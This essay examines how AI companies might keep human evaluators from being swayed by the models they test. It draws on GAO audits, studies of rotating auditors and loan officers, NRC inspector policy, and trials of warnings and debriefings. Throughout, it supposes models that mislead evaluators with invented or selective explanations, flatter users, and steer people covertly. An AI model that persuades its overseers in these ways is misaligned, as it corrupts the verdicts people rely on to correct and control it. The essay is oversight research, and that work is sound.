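GAO (2026) reported in July that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had carried out only one of the 14 recommendations GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025. GAO still listed the risks in personnel vetting among matters needing prompt attention. It has also assessed the cost estimate and schedule of the government's new computer system for background investigations. Cost and schedule are reasonable things to audit, but they don't measure whether a program prevents leaks.

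The most detailed recent audit, GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), checked 305 statistics that seven agencies had reported for one quarter of 2024. Together, these agencies report on more than 90% of people with clearances. GAO found 39% of the statistics inaccurate and another 24% incomplete, and most of the inaccurate ones were off by at least half. Of the statistics on continuous vetting, 86% were inaccurate or incomplete. Even the statistics that passed may be wrong, because GAO could check only whether they matched the agencies' own case records.

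The agencies report activity rather than results, so better record-keeping would not show whether the programs work. They count investigations, decisions and alerts, and measure how long the process takes. A rise in alerts could mean that more employees are in trouble, that the software has become more sensitive or that it is producing more false alarms. GAO noted in April 2026 that in 2023 a defense agency identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to get classified information or technology from contractors. That count covers only what the agency noticed, so it is also unclear how many attempts succeeded undetected.

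To estimate how much harm continuous vetting has prevented, the government would have to compare leaks among staff who came under it early with leaks among similar staff who came under it later. This would be hard because espionage is so rare. Herbig's 209 cases over almost seven decades average about three a year, among a very large number of people with access to secrets. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which reviews 35 years of research, concludes that there has been progress in understanding and reducing some types of threat but that significant gaps remain.

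An AI company could repeat the mistake by reporting how many evaluators it debriefed, how many contact reports it received and how many conversations its software flagged. It could instead report how many verdicts a second reviewer overturned and what share of those reversals further testing supported, which would be more informative. The company may also find results easier to measure than the government does, since evaluators give verdicts regularly and misjudging a model is surely more common than espionage.

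### Evaluators with nothing to hide

The people in the case files generally knew that they were breaking rules, even when someone had deceived them about the purpose. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, believed that the secrets he was passing to a friend would go to Taiwan, but the friend was working for China. Even so, an FBI camera recorded Bergersen saying that he would go to jail if anyone found out. Investigators can look for signs of that knowledge, such as hidden payments, false names on forms and nervousness during a polygraph. An evaluator whom a model has persuaded would not show these signs, because she writes what she believes in the usual report, with her manager's approval.

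Shaw and Sellers use a definition of an insider that includes people who do harm unwittingly, but their critical path ends in a hostile act, and they write that normal, well-adjusted people don't commit such acts. Normal people do, however, change their minds in conversation, and in the policy experiments described earlier, models were persuasive with nearly every group of participants. A company therefore has little reason to expect that only troubled evaluators would be affected.

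Influence also doesn't have to follow stress. Like Allan Brooks in his first days with ChatGPT, an evaluator who enjoys working with a model may be happier than she has been for months. Her late evenings with it would look like dedication rather than a warning sign, and her managers might put her in charge of testing the next version because she knows the model so well.

A checklist built from the critical path could therefore pick out the wrong person. An evaluator who argues with her managers because they keep dismissing a fault she has found would be marked down for conflict and disgruntlement, while a cheerful colleague who has accepted the model's explanation of it would score well. The company would do better to have someone else test the fault without seeing either evaluator's conclusion or the model's explanation.

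## Studies of rotating inspectors, auditors and loan officers

Some employers rotate their inspectors, auditors or loan officers on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone doubts their judgment. Accounting firms replace the partner who leads a client's audit, banks move loan officers to new borrowers, and the American nuclear regulator relocates the inspectors it stations at power plants. Researchers have measured how judgments change around some of these handovers, and their results are the closest available evidence on whether limiting a relationship improves judgment.

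Rotation could improve judgments in two ways. It can end the relationship between an overseer and the party she judges before it becomes close. It can also make her more careful, because a successor will soon examine the same borrower or accounts and may expose what she got wrong or left out. An AI company needs to know which effect produces the improvement, because it could get the second without strictly limiting anyone's hours with a model.

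### Factory auditors who return

Many large companies buy from factories they do not own and rely on auditors to check working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits, conducted by one large auditing firm at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The auditors worked through a standard list of possible violations, such as child labor or blocked emergency exits, and marked each one as present or absent. The paper examined whether a team recorded fewer violations when at least one member had audited the factory before.

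Factories fix problems between audits, and returning auditors necessarily come to later audits, so a simple comparison of returning and new auditors would be misleading. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. The auditing firm told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so there is little reason to suspect that it sent familiar auditors to factories that had improved. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

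| Comparison | Difference in violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| An auditor on the team had visited the factory before, versus none had | −0.3 |
| The factory or its agent paid for the audit, versus the buyer paid | −0.6 |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | +0.14 |
| All-female team, versus all-male | +0.35 |
| Mixed team, versus all-male | Nearly +0.5 |
| The factory's fourth audit, versus its first | −2.8 |

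Having a familiar auditor lowered the number of violations reported by about 4%, half as much as having the factory pay for the audit. Two more training courses for the auditor would roughly offset that drop. The study measured familiarity only as yes or no, so it can't show whether a fifth visit does more harm than a second. Evidence of that kind would be needed to justify a limit on contact.

The researchers also did not know how many violations each factory really had. They suspected that returning auditors miss violations because they recheck the areas they noticed last time and grow sympathetic to the managers. But an auditor who knows a factory may also have a good reason to excuse something that a new auditor would record. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which new government inspectors recorded everything because they lacked the confidence to judge which violations were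 dangerous. Sound judgment may therefore explain some of the missing 0.3 violations.

Experience in the job had the opposite effect from familiarity with the factory. Teams recorded more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked for the auditing firm, though each further year added less. By the study's estimates, a team whose longest-serving member has five years' service records about a fifth more violations than a team whose longest-serving member has one. Even if someone on the experienced team has visited the factory before, that team still records roughly 15% more than the inexperienced team on its first visit.

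So it matters where an AI company finds the replacement. If two experienced evaluators swap models, each keeps her general skill and loses only her knowledge of her old model. If the company instead replaces an experienced evaluator with a recruit, it could easily lose more than it gains, judging by the factory figures.

### Bribery with partners and with strangers

Familiarity can also make corruption easier. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* cites estimates that some developing countries lose 30% or more of their customs revenue to corruption. Some customs administrations respond by moving officers between offices at regular intervals. The German federal government also rotates staff as a precaution.

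In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, Abbink tested rotation in a laboratory game, with participants playing potential bribers and public officials. Participants kept the same partner throughout in one version and were randomly paired in every round in the other. Random pairing significantly reduced the level of bribes and the frequency of inefficient decisions resulting from them. Because the two versions differed in who met whom, the experiment is good evidence that breaking up a relationship can improve conduct even when no successor checks earlier work.

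In later experiments, officials behaved better with strangers, but bribers' responses varied. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return the favor after taking a bribe from a stranger. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favor. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer inefficient decisions.

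The relationship in these games is a bargain between a briber and an official. The briber pays first and has to trust the official to deliver, which is easier if they will meet again and can reward or punish each other. An evaluator who has grown fond of a model, by contrast, may soften a report without expecting anything in return, and a new evaluator may do the same within days if the model is charming enough. Employers also cannot rotate people as often as the experimenters did, because an evaluator who met a different model in every session would never learn enough about any of them.

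### Loan officers who expect a successor

The best evidence on successors comes from *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008), which examined lending to small and medium-sized businesses by a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each business had a single loan officer, who managed its relationship with the bank, recommended how much to lend it, and rated its risk every month from 1 (safest) to 5. Because officers rated borrowers whose loans they had recommended, a bad rating could reflect badly on them as well as on the borrower.

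The bank recommended that no officer manage a business for more than three years. Officers could therefore see a handover coming, and its timing depended on when they had taken on the business, not on how the business was doing. To judge whether the ratings were honest, the researchers compared them with the businesses' later defaults and with other banks' ratings of the same businesses, which Argentina keeps in a public register.

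During the first two years of a relationship, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than those of other banks and worse at predicting default. By the end of the second year, businesses rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, after accounting for the other banks' ratings. In the third year, as the handover approached, the excess optimism disappeared. By the end of that year, businesses rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than those rated 1, so the ratings again distinguished good borrowers from bad ones.

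The ratings recovered in the third year, when the officers had known the borrower longest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if growing attachment had caused the optimism. They also recovered among officers who ended up keeping the borrower past the third year. The ratings improved because officers expected a successor, so the bank benefited before it had moved anyone. A second rating, which a computer calculated from verifiable data without the officer's opinion, showed no such pattern, so the businesses had probably not changed.

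Hertzberg and colleagues could also see why officers withheld bad news and why they stopped. After an officer downgraded a business in the third year of the relationship, the bank gave her 15% fewer businesses to manage. If her successor exposed the problem instead, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor suffered no penalty for reporting bad news in the first six months, since nobody could blame the new officer for it. So outgoing officers usually reported problems first, and downgrades were ten times more likely in the third year than after the handover.

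At the bank, the incoming officers' ratings predicted default as well as the outgoing officers' did, so the newcomers did not invent faults to get credit for finding them. But the oldest quarter of officers did not change their ratings as rotation approached, presumably because their reputations were already secure. Rotation might also fail to change the ratings of an AI company's most senior evaluators, whose verdicts probably have the most influence.

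Evaluators do not usually build the model they test, so they have less to hide than the loan officers did. In Argentina, the distortion was stronger among officers who had arranged more of the lending. An evaluator's closest equivalent is her own earlier verdict. If she approved one version of a model in March and in June discovers a serious fault that the March version also had, reporting it means admitting she missed it. If she knows a colleague will test the same model in July, she has a strong reason to report the fault herself, provided the company is more lenient when an evaluator admits a mistake than when a colleague exposes it.

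Expecting a successor encourages people to report what they already know. It has much less effect on an evaluator who believes a model's bad argument, because she has no bad news to hold back. It might lead her to repeat a test she would otherwise have trusted, but her successor would probably have to make any correction, and may have only a few days to do so before the release.

### When the successor cannot check

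A loan officer's successor can expose only the problems she can verify. In *Costs of Job Rotation*, Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020) studied a state-owned Indian bank that also rotated its loan officers after about three years, and found the opposite result. The bank lent to farmers who had no financial records and paid no taxes. An officer had to judge whether a farmer was honest and could rely on friends and family in a bad year, and later officers could not easily tell how carefully she had judged.

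Every crop loan was due in full after 12 months, so an officer nearing the end of her three-year term knew that her successor would be in charge when the loan fell due. Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected term were 10% more likely to default than her earlier ones. The figure was 18% for loans made in the last three months and 22% for those made in the last month.

Bhowal and colleagues concluded that loans handed to a successor did worse because departing officers had made less effort to choose good borrowers, since nobody could hold them responsible for the result. Two findings suggest that the successor's unfamiliarity with the farmers was not the cause. Loans whose officer was due to move but stayed also did worse than loans for which nobody had expected a handover, although the same officer managed them throughout. And rotation harmed loans to farmers who already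 had a relationship with the officer no more than loans to new ones. The researchers also found signs that successors made less effort to recover loans they had not made.

The bank recorded whether a farmer had defaulted before, so any successor to a loan officer could easily check. For this part of the farmers' history, rotation worked as it had in Argentina. Near the end of their terms, officers became less likely to lend to farmers with a past default.

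An evaluator's work contains both kinds of information. A successor can read the transcripts and rerun the prompts, so a departing evaluator would struggle to hide a failure in the logs. It is harder for the successor to tell which lines of inquiry her predecessor considered but didn't pursue. An evaluator who expects to leave in two weeks may put little effort into an experiment that would take six, especially if her successor would get the credit. A company could reduce this problem by not starting long experiments just before a handover, or by letting the person who designs an experiment finish it.

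The timing of the handover is harder to get right. Among the Indian loans that changed officers, those from officers who served their full term defaulted more than those from officers whom the bank moved early. The early moves were unscheduled, so these officers had less chance to plan for them. Bhowal and colleagues call this evidence suggestive at best, because they did not know exactly why the bank moved people. Still, the evidence suggests a conflict with the Argentine result, in which officers became honest because they knew when the handover would come. A company might get some of both benefits by telling evaluators that a colleague will take over at some point in each campaign, but not when.

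### Audit partners and audit firms

Financial audits could benefit from both effects of rotation. An incoming partner has no relationship with the client's managers, and the outgoing partner knows that a colleague will soon see her work. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used data from China on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts. They found higher-quality audits in the years immediately before and after a mandatory change of the partner in charge. The new partner can't have caused the improvement before the change. It seems more likely that the outgoing partner expected a colleague to see her work, as the Argentine loan officers did in their third year.

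American studies have found no such gain. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead and reviewing partners on a public company's audit to rotate at least every five years. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* identified mandatory changes from companies' official filings and compared audit quality using several measures and control groups. Rotation did not materially improve quality on any measure. The only statistically significant evidence was of lower quality. Companies were somewhat more likely to have to correct their published accounts later if the audit followed a change of partner, particularly when the accounting firm was fairly new to the client.

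CPA Practice Advisor (2020), a trade publication that covered this study and a second one, also reports that audit quality did not fall significantly over a partner's five years with a client. If five years do not noticeably impair a partner's judgment, replacing her fixes little, and the accounting firm loses her knowledge of the client. But all these partners were subject to the five-year limit, so the finding can't show whether quality would have fallen by the eighth or tenth year. Partners also knew throughout that a successor was coming, which may have kept them careful.

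The Chinese and American results may differ partly because of what the researchers could observe. An audit adjustment corrects a mistake that the auditor caught, while a later correction to published accounts involves one that she missed and somebody else discovered. Many missed mistakes may never come to light. The two countries' audit markets and legal systems also differ, so it is hard to say which result would apply elsewhere. An AI company that counted only the faults its evaluators found could have a similar problem, because a newcomer may find more of the obvious faults but miss a serious one that appears only after release.

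Some reformers have wanted to go further and rotate whole accounting firms. After studying the idea for Congress, the GAO concluded in 2003 that it "may not be the most efficient way" to make auditors more independent and audits better. Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* recounts that the GAO cited the cost of changing auditors and the loss of the old firm's knowledge of the client. The GAO based its conclusion on a judgment of likely benefits and drawbacks, not on a trial. Robert Whited, who co-wrote one of the American partner studies, told CPA Practice Advisor that the findings are relevant to firm rotation too, because its supporters make a similar argument about fresh eyes.

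A new audit partner usually inherits the rest of the team and the firm's files, while a new firm starts with much less. An AI company faces the same choice between rotating evaluators within a team and hiring a new outside organization for each model. The new organization would have less of a bond with the model or the company, but it might have only three weeks to learn what the old one already knew. If the company is worried about one person's judgment, it would lose less knowledge by replacing her and keeping her team's records.

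### Inspectors stationed at the site

Inspectors who work every day beside what they inspect may be in the position most like an AI evaluator's. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear sites since 1978. They can notice small changes that a visitor would miss, but they also see the plant's staff every day and may come to share the staff's view of what is normal.

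The NRC has tried to keep inspectors objective by relocating them. In a review of the program, NRC staff reported that the five-year relocation policy then in force appeared to have helped (NRC, 1997). They were nevertheless planning a pilot program with a seven-year limit and working out how to assess the effects of the longer stay. Their stated aim was to balance objectivity and experience. The favorable assessment is weak evidence, because if all inspectors leave within five years, there are no longer-serving inspectors to compare them with. A pilot with longer stays could provide that comparison.

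Five years of full-time work is about 10,000 hours. The Argentine and Indian banks moved people after three years, and American audit partners can stay with a client for five, though they don't spend all of that time on one client. An evaluator who has tested a model for four months has had several hundred hours of contact with it, and the company may replace the model within a year or two. These rules are therefore not a precedent for moving evaluators after 300 or 600 hours. A persuasive model may affect people much faster than a power plant's managers do, but showing that would require evidence about models.

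Other NRC rules may be more useful to an AI company than the limit itself. NRC (2026) instructions that seem to cover sites other than reactors require resident inspectors to spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, explicitly to improve their objectivity. An evaluator could likewise spend a week testing a different developer's model. If she has stopped noticing that the model she oversees flatters users or makes excuses, the contrast might help her notice it again. She would miss little work and keep her role, though none of the studies here measures whether such a break helps.

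The NRC also tries to prevent the loss of knowledge that rotation causes. Under the same instructions, an incoming inspector typically overlaps with the outgoing one for about three months. NRC's *Resident Inspector Site Turnover* (2025) sets out a formal process meant to make newcomers familiar enough with the site to inspect it properly and respond to an emergency. An AI company would rarely have three months for this, since that is most of a testing campaign. A long overlap could also pass on the predecessor's opinions along with her knowledge. The company might do better to have the new evaluator test the model for a few days and write down her impressions before she talks to her predecessor.

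Relocation is also hard on the inspectors. The NRC tracks whether it can recruit and retain them, using indicators set out in its *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025). A job that requires a family to move every few years is presumably harder to fill. Evaluators can change models without moving, so the main drawback for them would be giving up work in which they have become expert.

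The NRC does not rely on relocation alone. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* says that industry feedback and internal reviews had shown that managers needed to stay involved in inspectors' work on site. It defines objectivity partly by how an inspector carries out the NRC's programs, which a supervisor can observe without guessing how the inspector feels about the plant's staff.

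American bank regulators also keep examiners inside the largest banks and rotate those in charge, for much the same reasons. The findings on loan officers in Argentina apply only partly to examiners, because an examiner has not made the loans she assesses. Like an evaluator, she mainly has her own past assessments to defend. She may also hope to work for the bank one day, and rotation does not remove that hope if she can still apply there later.

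*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes embedding teams of federal examiners in the companies that develop the most advanced models, modeled on bank and nuclear oversight. It does not specify how long an examiner could stay at one company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators have continuous access to a developer's internal systems and staff, and treats the duration of an assessment as one of the main design questions. The evaluating organization could keep continuous access while rotating the people it sends.

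One way to keep the advantages of long contact is to let resident examiners advise while someone else gives the verdict. In a scenario by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), examiners work alongside a fictional developer for months. When the company is about to deploy its newest model internally, a separate team from a national laboratory comes to evaluate the model. Each member specializes in one kind of risk and tests for it at every developer. These evaluators would gain experience in the job without much familiarity with any one company. In the factory audits, that combination was associated with the most recorded violations.

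### From human clients to models

In these professions, much of the benefit of rotation comes from correcting conflicts of interest involving money or careers. A factory that pays for its own audit can hire a different auditor, a briber offers cash, and an Argentine loan officer lost part of her portfolio for reporting bad news. An evaluator gets none of these incentives from a model. If rotation helps inspectors mainly by interrupting such incentives, it will help evaluators less than the studies suggest.

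The company that makes the model pays the evaluator, and it usually wants to release the model. Moving her to another of its models does not change this pressure. In the factory audits, payment by the audited party made twice as much difference as having a familiar auditor. An AI company that rotated its evaluators every two months but let the product team decide their bonuses may well be addressing the smaller problem.

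An overseer's bond with a model may also differ from an inspector's bond with a plant manager. The manager becomes friendly with an inspector over years and has to start again with the next one, whereas a model can be warm and attentive to every new evaluator from the first message. Rotation does little good if the influence comes that early or affects every evaluator alike, as the earlier arithmetic showed. We can't tell from the factory, audit and banking studies whether a model's influence works this way, because the clients in those studies were thousands of different businesses run by different people.

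Findings on the harm of inexperience probably apply to AI evaluators better than findings on the benefit of distance. Newcomers to factory auditing recorded fewer violations, and American audits may have become slightly worse after a change of partner. A new evaluator has to learn which prompts a model handles differently from its predecessor, which odd answers are harmless, and which refusals fail on the fifth attempt. She is likely to miss some faults while she learns, and the model's behavior may change again before she has caught up.

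The expectation of a successor should carry over too, because it depends on the evaluator's employer and colleagues, not on what the model can offer. At the start of a campaign, a company could tell each evaluator that a colleague with full access to the logs will take over the model for part of it and repeat some of her work, and that correcting an earlier verdict will not count against her. She would remain available to answer questions and could return to the model afterwards, so the company would keep what she had learned.

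## Trials of warnings, debriefing and psychological support

Rotating evaluators or letting them know that someone will succeed them may change how they work, but it doesn't undo what a model has already persuaded them of. A company might try to prevent this persuasion by warning evaluators before they start, or to reverse its effects by debriefing them when they finish. Debriefing can be used to correct beliefs, support the person and gather information. Researchers have mostly studied these three aims separately, and a method that achieves one can fail at another.

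### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

People sometimes keep a false belief after learning that they were misled, which psychologists call belief perseverance. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. Each participant tried an unfamiliar task and was told that she had done well or badly. The researchers had assigned the results at random, and they later explained this to her thoroughly. Participants still tended to judge their own ability by the false result. Observers who had watched the whole procedure, including the explanation, also tended to judge the participants' ability by it.

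Another version of the debriefing also described belief perseverance, so that participants knew their impression might persist even after they learned that its basis was false. This generally removed their mistaken views of themselves. It is less clear how well it would work for an evaluator, whose impression, like the observers', is of someone or something else.

A belief may survive correction because people have since built other beliefs on it. Suppose a model tells an evaluator that a particular safeguard causes its refusals, and she reads the next 50 transcripts with that in mind. If she later learns that the safeguard doesn't exist, she will drop the claim but may keep the conclusions she drew from the transcripts. A debriefing would have to review those conclusions too.

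### Correcting what a model said

A specific enough correction can remove the whole effect of a misleading conversation, at least for a while. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it, typically for five to ten minutes. Participants who had heard the case for the theory then had a two-stage debriefing. They first read that the AI might have used false or invented information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked with a fresh copy of a model, which had the full transcript and the first model's instructions, and had to rebut each false claim.

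In the first experiment, the misleading conversation raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The debriefing lowered it by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, which used a model with its normal safeguards, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 15.4 after the debriefing. In the last experiment, participants whose model had argued against the theory also got a correction and kept their more accurate beliefs, so a good debriefing evidently doesn't have to make people doubt everything a model told them.

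The researchers measured belief immediately after the correction, so the false belief may have partly returned later. They also did not test the written notice alone. The second conversation probably caused most of the drop in belief, because similar conversations lowered belief by 12 or 13 points among people whom no model had misled. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, Costello and colleagues linked larger drops in belief to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. A debriefer who has the relevant test results may therefore do more to correct an evaluator's false beliefs than a sympathetic one who lacks them.

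About nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, so it did no harm that participants ended up believing them less than they had at the start. But a model can give an evaluator bad reasons for a true conclusion. If it defends a working safeguard with invented facts, rebutting those facts could leave the evaluator too suspicious of the safeguard.

A company would also have to find out which of the model's claims were false. The correcting model in the experiments had access to the first model's instructions, but a company has no such document if the model learned its behavior in training. Some misleading arguments also contain few false statements. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the theories by 4.6 points on average, partly by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context. The debriefer would have to supply that context.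 By then she may know enough to give the verdict herself, though the debriefing would still help the company keep the evaluator on the project.

Less specific debriefings have done worse. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contentious subjects while an AI suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the AI's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor debriefing others immediately afterwards reduced the shift.

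The slanted suggestions influenced participants more as sentence completions than as text to read, partly because participants had worked the views into their own writing. An evaluator who lets a model complete sentences in her safety report would be doing the same, and might later defend the model's wording as her own opinion.

A debriefing may also come too late to change a decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help. Some chatbots steered them toward titles that the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. After the researchers revealed the steering and identified the sponsored titles, that share fell by only about five percentage points. People may have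 kept their books because they liked them, but the result suggests that a company should debrief an evaluator before she gives her verdict, while she has no decision to defend.

### Warnings before a conversation

A warning is easier to give than a debriefing, and the company can give it without knowing what the model will say. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a model about politics, some participants read that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and may present information selectively. They also read that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, some also learned which side the model would argue for.

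Overall, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with an uncertainty range of 37% to 60%. Telling people which side the model was on made no clear difference. This is useful for a company that doesn't know which way, if any, a model will push its evaluators.

Orchinik and Rand did not measure whether the warnings made people trust accurate information less. Participants' general trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be due to chance. But the models in these experiments were all used to win arguments, so the results don't show how a warned person responds to a model that is correcting a mistake.

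DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, told ChatGPT to talk people out of economic misconceptions while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some of the 2,144 participants read a message saying that ChatGPT's training data favored the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this message weakened the correction by 28% and slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34% fully reversed their view without a warning and 22% with it. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

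This message accused the model of partisan bias, whereas Orchinik and Rand's described a general weakness of language models. The general warning might therefore do less damage to accurate information, but it could still do some. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, a 2026 study of health information, messages about the risks of language models lowered people's general trust in them by 0.45 standard deviations but did not, overall, make people more confident about when to rely on a model. An evaluator who became more suspicious but no more discerning might just replace one kind of wrong verdict with another.

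The content of a warning matters too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points when they got no notice and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. Nearly everyone already knew it was AI, as evaluators do. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. A company can rarely give its evaluators such a notice, because one purpose of testing is to find out whether a model steers people without being instructed to.

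Warnings have also failed outside political argument. Salvi and colleagues told some book buyers that the chatbot would promote certain titles, and labeled those titles. Of the buyers who were warned, 56% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those who weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that warnings may work differently when a conversation concerns facts. Whether a model's safeguard fails is a factual question, so a company should not count on a warning to halve the model's influence on its evaluators.

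Evaluators would also see the warning far more often than the participants did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to a disclosure, and these experiments tested a single conversation. An evaluator who sees the same message each morning when she opens the testing tool may no longer read it by her fourth month.

Regular feedback may help more than a repeated warning. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model. For some participants the model always argued for the right answer, at least until the last question, and for others it argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable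 one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable model persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%, so they had not learned from the conversations whether to trust the model.

This weakens the argument that an evaluator who has talked with a model for hundreds of hours must know how far to trust it. She learns that from experience only if she regularly finds out whether the model's explanations were right. A company could give her a weekly list of explanations she had accepted that later tests contradicted. But the company would have to run those tests promptly, and some explanations of a model's behavior are hard to test at all.

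### Counseling after distressing work

Debriefing to protect people's health began with efforts to maintain soldiers' morale after combat, and spread to civilian life in the 1980s. In a typical session, people go over what happened, what they thought and how they felt. The person leading it assures them that their reactions are normal and helps them plan ahead. Some British police forces, and banks in Britain and Australia, made these sessions compulsory after traumatic incidents. Employers assumed that the sessions would prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and perhaps also lawsuits over it.

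In the Cochrane systematic review *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002) examined 15 trials. A single individual debriefing session did not prevent PTSD, and there was no evidence that it reduced depression or anxiety. In one trial, the odds of having PTSD a year later were 2.5 times as high among people who had the session. If 10% of people would otherwise have had PTSD, that would raise the share to about 22%.

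The evidence that debriefing does harm is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't help. The odds in that trial were plausibly anywhere from 1.2 to 5.1 times as high, and most of the 15 trials were of poor quality. But a session could plausibly do harm, because many people recover from trauma without treatment and a compulsory session makes even them relive it.

Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should stop, and suggested a "screen and treat" approach instead. An employer using it would check people for symptoms after an incident and arrange treatment for those who need it. Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, found some benefits from programs with several sessions, but the evidence was too uncertain to recommend them for everyone exposed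 to a traumatic event.

These trials involved people who had been through a traumatic event within the past month. A red-teamer's distress may build up over weeks of producing disturbing material, so a company would have to repeat the screening during a campaign. The Cochrane review also excluded debriefings of people deceived in experiments. Its findings count against making every tester relive her worst sessions, but not against correcting an evaluator's false beliefs.

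*When Testing AI Tests Us* proposes that red-teamers borrow exercises from actors, who sometimes begin to mistake a character's thoughts for their own. A tester could imagine the malicious user she plays as a separate person working beside her. She could also keep a separate computer profile and chat application for red-teaming, and talk with other testers afterwards about how the role felt. The paper reports no trial of these exercises with red-teamers. Even if they do separate a tester from the character she plays, they would not necessarily help someone who has grown fond of the model.

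The same paper cites a study in which content moderators who talked with colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. The most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to seek counseling, so this doesn't show that counseling fails. Other moderators said they feared counselors would report them to their employer, which is another reason to keep counseling separate from decisions about who may judge a model.

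If testers discuss the model while supporting their colleagues, they may also pass on their opinions of it, leaving the company with fewer people who can review it independently. *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests that red-teamers from different companies could meet to talk about their feelings without discussing confidential findings, which would avoid much of this problem.

### Finding out what the model did

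A company can also use a debriefing to learn how a model treated the people who tested it. Salvi and colleagues found that few people notice when a chatbot is steering them. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books openly, 22% of participants reported any bias, and 15% did when it was instructed to hide its intent. But when participants did notice, the titles they identified as promoted were usually sponsored, on average 80% of them in the first case and 68% in the second.

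A company should therefore investigate when an evaluator says that a model pushed her toward a conclusion, but it should not be reassured when she reports no such pressure. Because the logs already show what the model wrote, a debriefing is more useful for learning what the logs leave out, such as which explanations she believed without testing and which odd results she decided to ignore.

Undercover police officers combine several of these difficulties. They may play a role for months and form relationships with the people they investigate, and their superiors depend on their reports. The FBI has a safeguard program that assesses its undercover staff before, during and after assignments. An AI company could copy the assessment before assignments, since without one it can't tell whether an evaluator has become less critical or was always lenient. But the program's existence is not evidence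 that it works. To find out, an agency would have to compare monitored officers with similar unmonitored ones, and check the accuracy of their reports as well as their health.

### Evaluators who feel unaffected

The simplest debriefing would ask an evaluator whether the model had influenced her, but a "no" would tell her manager very little. In the autocomplete experiments, most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own attitudes had moved. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants rated their model about equally unbiased whether it had argued for or against the theory. The Transmitter describes other research in which people often called flattering models "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated people's own views back to them.

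People can also become better protected without feeling more alert. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), one kind of prompt, shown when a chatbot used a manipulative tactic, made people comply with it less often, but they reported no more awareness of such tactics than people who saw no prompt. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a 15-minute exercise in which people played a language model in training. The exercise made AI less persuasive to them and raised their AI literacy scores, but those scores did not predict how far a model persuaded them. An evaluator's confidence that she can spot manipulation, or her high score on a course about it, is therefore a poor reason to excuse her from other checks.

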